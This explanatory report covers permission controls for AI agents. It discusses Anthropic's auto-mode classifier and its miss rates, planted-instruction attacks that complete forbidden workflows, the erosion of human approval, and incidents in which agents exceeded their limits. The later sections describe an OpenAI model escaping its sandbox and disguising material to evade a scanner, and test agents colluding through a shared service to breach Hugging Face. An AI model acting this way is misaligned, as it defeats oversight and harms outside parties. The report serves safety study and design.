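The classifier does not see search results, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic tried adding the removed material back, but this made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When shown only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

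When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent now keeps working in such a run. A deployer who wants repeated refusals to stop an unattended run has to arrange that separately. If the review runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

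### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Attempt allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

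The second stage cuts needless interruptions from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set may also lean towards obvious cases, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, and so leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

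In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying that it could overwrite the shared history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

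In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same system and found that it missed 81.0% of overreaching actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the target, the reach of the action or its risk is not. The requests cover four jobs, each in 32 versions: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files. According to Machine Heart's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the versions combine four degrees of precision in the request, four sizes of possible damage and two levels of risk.

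The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 and allowed 115. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. Edits to files in the project folder belong to tier 2 and never reach the classifier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) and, calculated from the published rates, 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier reviewed the other 64 and allowed them, which gave it a miss rate of 70.3% on the unauthorised actions it reviewed.

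Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because the 81% includes actions that nothing reviewed, so 70.3% is the closer comparison with Anthropic's figure for its classifier. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Anthropic took its 52 cases from real work, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote requests close to the line between authorised and unauthorised. They say the two results reflect different workloads and do not contradict each other. The judges also differed. In AmPermBench, another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification, and people can reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits.

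The probability that a user's agent will do harm also depends on how often the agent overreaches, so neither figure measures it. AmPermBench is more useful for showing where the classifier is weak. Machine Heart reports that auto mode missed 94.4% of overreaching actions in the requests with the least potential damage and 77.6% in those with the most. A deployer with a few irreplaceable targets should therefore protect them with deny rules.

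An automated reviewer lowers the expected loss but sets no maximum. Suppose a fault made all 200 of the refund agent's daily payments wrong. A reviewer that missed 17% of them would let through 34, worth $1,700, and one that missed 81% would let through 162, worth $8,100. These rates are for coding agents and may not apply to refunds, but the shop's own cap limits the loss to $10,000 a day however many the reviewer misses.

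Anthropic has changed auto mode since these tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the mode would become the default for most subscribers on 14 August, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request. Before a push, which uploads code to a shared server, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives a report of what work is there.

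Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore probably extends to unfamiliar attacks. The 7% comes from deliberately malicious examples, so it can't be used to update the 17% or the 81%.

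A separate test of planted instructions is weak evidence for the classifier. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these safeguards, so auto mode had very few successful attacks left to prevent.

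The classifier still does not check edits inside the project folder, except in protected locations, so the coverage gap that Ji and colleagues measured remains part of the design. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A counter such as the shop's daily cap can add up payments, but it cannot detect harm that comes from a combination of harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The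 agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

Their Cumulative Consent Ledger keeps that history. A trusted recorder notes each tool call, the values in it and its actual effects, and ignores the agent's own description of its work. From these records the ledger maintains a lineage for every file. When the agent makes a new file *z* out of sources *z₁* to *zₖ*, the lineage *L* follows a simple rule:

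L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits at least the full history of everything that went into it, so copying or renaming a file does not erase its origin. A legitimate file of totals is also made from the raw invoices, so the ledger records both the file's sources and how the agent made it, and compares them with the user's restriction.

Before an action with outside effects, the ledger computes what the action would do given everything that came before it. It returns "unknown" if the records are incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. In the version that Hossain and colleagues tested as an automatic gate, both "unknown" and "violation" block the action. Because missing evidence has its own verdict, a deployer could also pass doubtful cases to a person.

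Tests of the gate used two small open models, each on 120 runs with an attack and 120 without. With the gate off, the first model carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of the 120 attacked runs, or 43.3%. With the gate on, it did so in 6, or 5.0%. The second model's count fell from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks with the gate on, the first falling from 104 to 100 of 120 and the second from 110 to 106.

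In the same test, the full system detected 69 violations at 80 checkpoints where the violation depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 without the ledger's lineage links and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. The approach adds a median of 24 milliseconds per check and makes no further calls to a language model.

These results depend on the recorder capturing everything, which few organisations could guarantee across all their tools. With part of the record missing, the ledger detected 51 of the 80, and because it blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. The attacks came from 24 scripted scenarios, repeated with different random settings, so the 120 runs provide much less evidence than 120 independent attacks would. Hossain and colleagues also showed the ledger's evidence to people on an approval screen, but the benefit was less certain.

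Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier to keep planted text out, which leaves the classifier with less information about where things came from. The ledger, by contrast, tracks origins closely, but only where it has a complete and trustworthy record. A deployer handling confidential files has more reason to maintain that record than one whose agent mostly edits code.

### Limits passed on to sub-agents

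An agent can give part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent, and the limits must apply to that agent too. For money, the shop can follow *Concordat* and have the first agent transfer part of its own allowance to the sub-agent. Similarly, a sub-agent must never receive more permissions than the agent that started it had. Anthropic's documentation describes one way to enforce this. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any permission mode in a sub-agent's own configuration and checks each of its actions with the same rules and classifier it uses for the parent agent.

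The same rules are not enough if the classifier misjudges who asked for the work. Inside a sub-agent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the parent requests looks authorised. For example, if a user asks for help with one stuck computing job and the parent tells a sub-agent to cancel every job in the queue, a reviewer with access to only the sub-agent's session would find a clear request to cancel them all. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the parent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's words, and blocks the sub-agent from starting if the task looks dangerous.

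A third check comes when the sub-agent finishes. A sub-agent given a harmless task may have read planted instructions along the way, so the classifier reviews its work and final report before the parent receives them. If something looks wrong, the parent still gets the report, with a security warning at the top. Like Yue's instruction, the warning is text for a model to read, and it cannot undo what the sub-agent has already done. The system still enforces the same rules on the parent's next action.

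An agent could also launch another agent that isn't subject to the limits. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from launching another one that would run without human approval or an isolated environment. It also reviews messages between agents before delivering them, so that an agent cannot use a message to hand off a task that the classifier would have stopped at delegation.

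## Do people keep checking once approval becomes routine?

Automated checks still leave some actions to a person. Podala Narasimha's gateway holds a production restart for the engineer on duty, and auto mode asks the user after repeated refusals. Asking a person adds protection only if they look at the requests and reject the bad ones. Many users of coding agents choose to see fewer requests as they gain experience.

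### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change the setting.

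Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

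The interruption rate suggests that experienced users follow the agent's work, but it does not show how much overreach they catch. In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to supply technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but stopping one was not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering.

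A person who monitors also has to be looking at the right time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (about one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The mass deletion in Malhotra's account took only 90 seconds.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among agents that customers built themselves, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

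### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and those sessions count as unattended operation even if the user is at the keyboard. At some point, 62% of users had chosen that mode or told the software to stop asking about system commands. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some system commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

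A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems, but it suggests that people give plans more thought than approval prompts.

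Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey in which 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7%.

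These developers relaxed more about some requests than others. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible, but it works only if developers can recognize which requests are risky.

### Requests that hide their effects

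A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. They traced 105 of these partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports had both problems.

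These are two different failures. In the larger group, nobody decided whether to allow the harmful action, often because the user had grown tired of earlier prompts. For example, one user switched off deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In the smaller group, even a careful reader could have approved the action. A developer who approves a normal build command cannot tell from its text that a compromised component will read their login key.

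Among the reports of harm where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so users could not rely on it to report the harm. The collection can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens, because people rarely post about sessions that went well.

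### One dangerous command

Measuring what approval catches requires showing people a request known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the test, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

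The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the classifier's own. A person who sees the same one-line prompt as the classifier adds little as a second check.

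Catch rates also fell during a session. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Repetition probably explains much of this fall, although testers who saw 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. But tiredness cannot be the main reason for the low average, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

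Anthropic published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked on artificial projects, with none of their own code or data at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing could do real harm. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results give a group average but can't show whether a few people are reliably good at spotting danger. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier better than vague requests do. On vague requests, Ji and colleagues found that the classifier missed 70% of the overreach it reviewed.

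The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not refuse everything, since the March version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but that was a different test of an earlier version.

An engineer guarding a live system would probably do better than 13.6%. These weaknesses could narrow the 75-point gap, but they seem unlikely to close it.

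Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The sample also leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

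The fewer bad requests staff catch, the more the shop can lose outside its agent's budget. The $10,000 daily cap covers only the refunds the agent settles alone, on the assumption that staff will stop bad ones among the other 1,800 requests. If the agent wrongly recommended paying 100 fraudulent claims of $80 in one day, staff who caught 60% of them would let $3,200 through, and staff who caught 14% would let $6,880 through. The shop should therefore put a daily limit on staff-approved refunds as well.

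### Supervising a simulated day

People can do much better than 14%. In Yan's experiment, 113 people with no software background each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

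Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The model could not block any actions, so participants still decided on all seven. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

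| Design | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the request comes, and these participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

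The reason they approved more than the other groups did is less clear. Some of the difference arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so did not see those requests. That cannot explain the whole result, since the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel that they have dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Participants had also said, before the day began, whether the assistant should do certain things. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later asked someone to approve an overreaching action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

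Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private information, although a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without stopping anything the tasks required. They could not have known this in advance, and "never" rules can block too much. Across all categories, they blocked 11 actions that participants needed.

Yan, the study's only author, assigned participants only partly at random. After the first round of recruitment, Yan placed every new participant in the group that wrote rules, to increase its size. Among the 94 people from the first round, that group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The gap was 20.1 points in the full sample, so the later recruits did not create it. The comparison with the second design is less certain because it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.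 Participants spent about 11 minutes on average on the whole study, including the questionnaires, and no real money or messages were at stake.

Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a deployer that asks its staff whether they feel in control of an agent will learn little about how much they catch.

### Why 60% in one study and 14% in the other

Almost four in ten actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, so Yan's participants had more reason to keep looking. They also read plain-language descriptions that gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas the testers read prompts about system commands. Yan's participants had only to supervise, but the testers were writing software at the same time.

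Session length matters less, because even the testers who met the dangerous command early caught it only about 17% of the time. The participants' questions were not always easier, either. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the task but seemed helpful, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. The same group caught about 68% of the other six overreaching actions.

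Most deployments probably resemble Anthropic's conditions more than Yan's, because bad requests are rare and the approver has other work to do. A deployer cannot make bad requests common, but it can control what the approver sees.

### What the approver sees

As part of their study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where each file came from, Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to decide 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth was the ledger, which showed the same facts as the log but arranged them around one statement of what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and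 would go to the auditor.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information made the largest difference. The effect of switching from the log to the ledger, which only reorganised the facts, is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The study had only 20 people per screen, too few to establish whether the ledger helps. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

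An approver could decide about 220 requests an hour with the short description, but only about 108 with the ledger. If a deployer can settle the safer half of the requests by rule, its staff can review the other half with the ledger in the same time.

People also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the evidence grew, so part of the gain may come from general caution. Half of the requests were malicious, which gave participants good reason to be alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, a loss of attention through repetition, to become the main risk where violations are rare.

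### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the system's state, and so is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. Someone who has not written a database query for a year is poorly prepared to judge whether an agent's query is safe.

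Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people supervise agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while checking an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read. Under that load they take shortcuts. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another, which Dhanorkar and colleagues found among experienced developers, is to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Each shortcut saves effort but gives the user less practice at judging the work, which makes the next decision harder to make well.

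The effect could also feed back into the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may unintentionally favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but have not measured it.

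Their argument combines two effects, one better supported than the other. Attention falls within a session, as the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests. Loss of skill would take months or years, and the evidence for it comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. None of the experiments above followed the same approvers long enough to test it. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users even points the other way, since they may have learned when to step in. But software is a favourable case, because developers can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent has no such test.

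People may also learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They answer the objection that well-trained models will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that training on people's preferences cannot repair oversight if those preferences already favour fluent and agreeable answers.

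Better explanations alone are not enough for tired reviewers, who may not use an explanation or may trust a wrong one. The consent-ledger results suggest that explanations help people who are paying attention, but the problem of keeping them attentive remains.

### Fewer decisions

Approvers stay more attentive if they face fewer requests, and enforced rules can decide requests that need no judgement. Yan's participants may have chosen "ask" so often because the four categories were too broad, or because they preferred to decide case by case. If breadth was the reason, narrower rules might work better, though Yan did not test any. For example, the shop could allow refunds under $50 on returned goods, refuse all refunds to accounts opened that day, and leave the rest to its staff.

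Yan suggests that software could propose such rules from a user's record. If someone has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the program could offer to allow those messages automatically and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Where people approve 97% of prompts, a program that learned from approvals would soon propose to allow nearly everything. A proposed rule should therefore be narrow, and the user should confirm it outside the stream of prompts.

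Another way to reduce requests is to delay the effect of the agent's changes. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, stores the agent's edits and deletions in a separate area and changes the real files only when the user accepts the result at the end. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. The system interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a login key, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

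In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it and needed the user less often. These tests evaluated the file system and did not measure how people behaved. Someone who reviews a whole afternoon's changes at once may skim them too, so the batches need to stay small enough to read.

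The shop could do the same with money. If its payment system held approved refunds until 5 p.m., an employee could look through the day's list once, sorted by customer and amount. Ten claims from one address would stand out, even though each looked harmless on its own.

### Review of the plan

Reviewing a plan gives people one substantial decision instead of many small ones, and Claude Code users do reject plans. But an agent may depart from the approved plan, so plan approval works as a control only if software enforces the plan.

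Suppose the shop's agent discovers that a batch of kettles was faulty and proposes to refund 140 customers $32 each, $4,480 in total. A manager checks the list against the supplier's notice and approves it. The gateway then allows only those 140 payments. The manager makes one decision with the relevant facts in view, and the approved plan becomes the agent's budget for the job.

### Keeping approvers alert

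For the decisions that remain, Mitchell and colleagues recommend making approval take more deliberate effort. In the shop, for example, an employee could look at the order, the photo and the customer's history, and record "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the agent's recommendation. This guards against automation bias, but it takes longer and people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, so a deployer would have to reserve it for the larger claims.

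Working conditions matter too. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also recommend that approvers should not gain from approving. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of claims closed, for example, has a reason to accept the agent's advice. Going by Anthropic's figures, 50 prompts in a session may be too many, at least for coding, and a deployer could test that threshold on its own staff.

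A deployer can watch for warning signs, such as decisions that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or plant errors to see whether approvers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without checking better. For example, an employee who knows the deployer times each decision can wait before clicking.

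Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents that work faster without such rules, but the low catch rates support it. Those rates do not show that monitoring is enough, because a person who is only watching may not stop a quick, irreversible action in time. Such actions seem to be rare, since Claude classed 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls in Anthropic's sample as irreversible. If a deployer required approval only for irreversible actions, its staff could spend several minutes on each.

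## What happens when no human is in the loop?

If a deployer requires approval only for irreversible actions, no human approves anything else the agent does. A mistake in those other actions stays in place until someone notices its effects, and other agents may build on it in the meantime.

Suppose one of the shop's agents misreads a photo and records that a customer has returned a kettle. The next morning a second agent reads the entry and pays the refund, while a third adds the kettle to the stock and sells it to someone else. The second and third agents did their jobs correctly, but they relied on a false entry. A person who had to approve that entry could have prevented all of this by rejecting it. If the finance manager notices the missing kettle a week later, she has to trace three actions through the log, because no person saw any of them.

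### Finished work that nobody checked

Unchecked work is common even when a person is waiting for the result. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 sessions of real work that one of them did with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes, and a classification program they wrote found no check after the last change in 224 of them (25.1%). Formal tests, running the changed program and opening the page in a browser all counted as checks.

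To correct for the classifier's mistakes, they inspected 30 episodes with each label. The classifier was right about 25 of the 30 it had called unverified and 29 of the 30 it had called verified, which gives:

share unverified = 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 23.4%

The first product counts only the flagged episodes that really lacked a check, and the second adds the unchecked ones the classifier missed. About one in four code-changing episodes therefore ended unverified (95% interval: 17.1% to 35.7%).

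The developer may have tested some of that code by hand, which the logs would not show, so less of it may have gone into use unchecked. But a check counted even if the code failed it. The figure also depends on what counts as a check, since the first version of the classifier gave 42.1%, and it describes one developer using one product. The agent's progress reports were even less reliable. It marked 322 to-do items complete after changing files, and 186 of them (57.8%) had no check in between.

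Khan and Kumar found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, with a median gap of 8.8 days. They did not measure how many of those files were unverified, but a developer could easily forget a doubtful change in that time.

Someone reconstructing the work afterwards depends on the log, and ordinary logs have gaps. In these sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, so a log of requests instead of results would list changes that never happened. The logs of 16 sessions also contained text that looked like passwords or access keys, so giving them to an outside auditor would be risky.

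### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

Some companies have already seen what capable agents do when nobody approves each step. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this as a limited, monitored internal deployment, although one of the failures it reports happened in a test. The model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's public instructions asked participants to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing website. After an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted its result to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants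 had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the blocked material so the scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, which is the problem the Cumulative Consent Ledger was built to solve.

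OpenAI paused access to the model. It trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs, built new tests from the failures and gave users a clearer view of each session. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention. It did not publish a catch rate or say how long it took to notice the original failures.

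In this case, nobody approved most of the model's actions, but people still examined them. The sandbox failed to contain the model, but OpenAI could still withdraw it altogether, which was a more important limit.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious case began in training runs and became public after a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

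The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. They got both through a shared service for installing software, by leaving messages for each other there and using its connection to reach the internet. According to an independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

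People had several chances to stop this. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the date of the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May |
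| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | On-call staff received an alert and let an evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, and the tests resumed |
| 8–12 July | Reopened their message board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
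| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and a day later it connected the agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in of 11 July. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw signs of the behaviour. On 27 June the on-call staff received an alert and could have stopped the evaluation, but decided that they did not need to. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

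The agents' errors built on one another. During training, agents that got round obstacles sometimes earned a higher reward, which can teach a model to do so again. In the test, one agent noted that it had no authority to attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few intervened to stop the transfer of private data. No person had authorised the attack, so what an agent did depended partly on which messages it had read.

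Many agents were working on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up and that those behind the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. A cap on effort per task would probably have ended many of these runs earlier, but it would not have fixed the weaknesses that let the agents out.

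OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates what its monitors would have caught in July, because OpenAI had used knowledge of the incident to improve them before making the estimate. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

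Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The log showed what the attackers had done but not who was running them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

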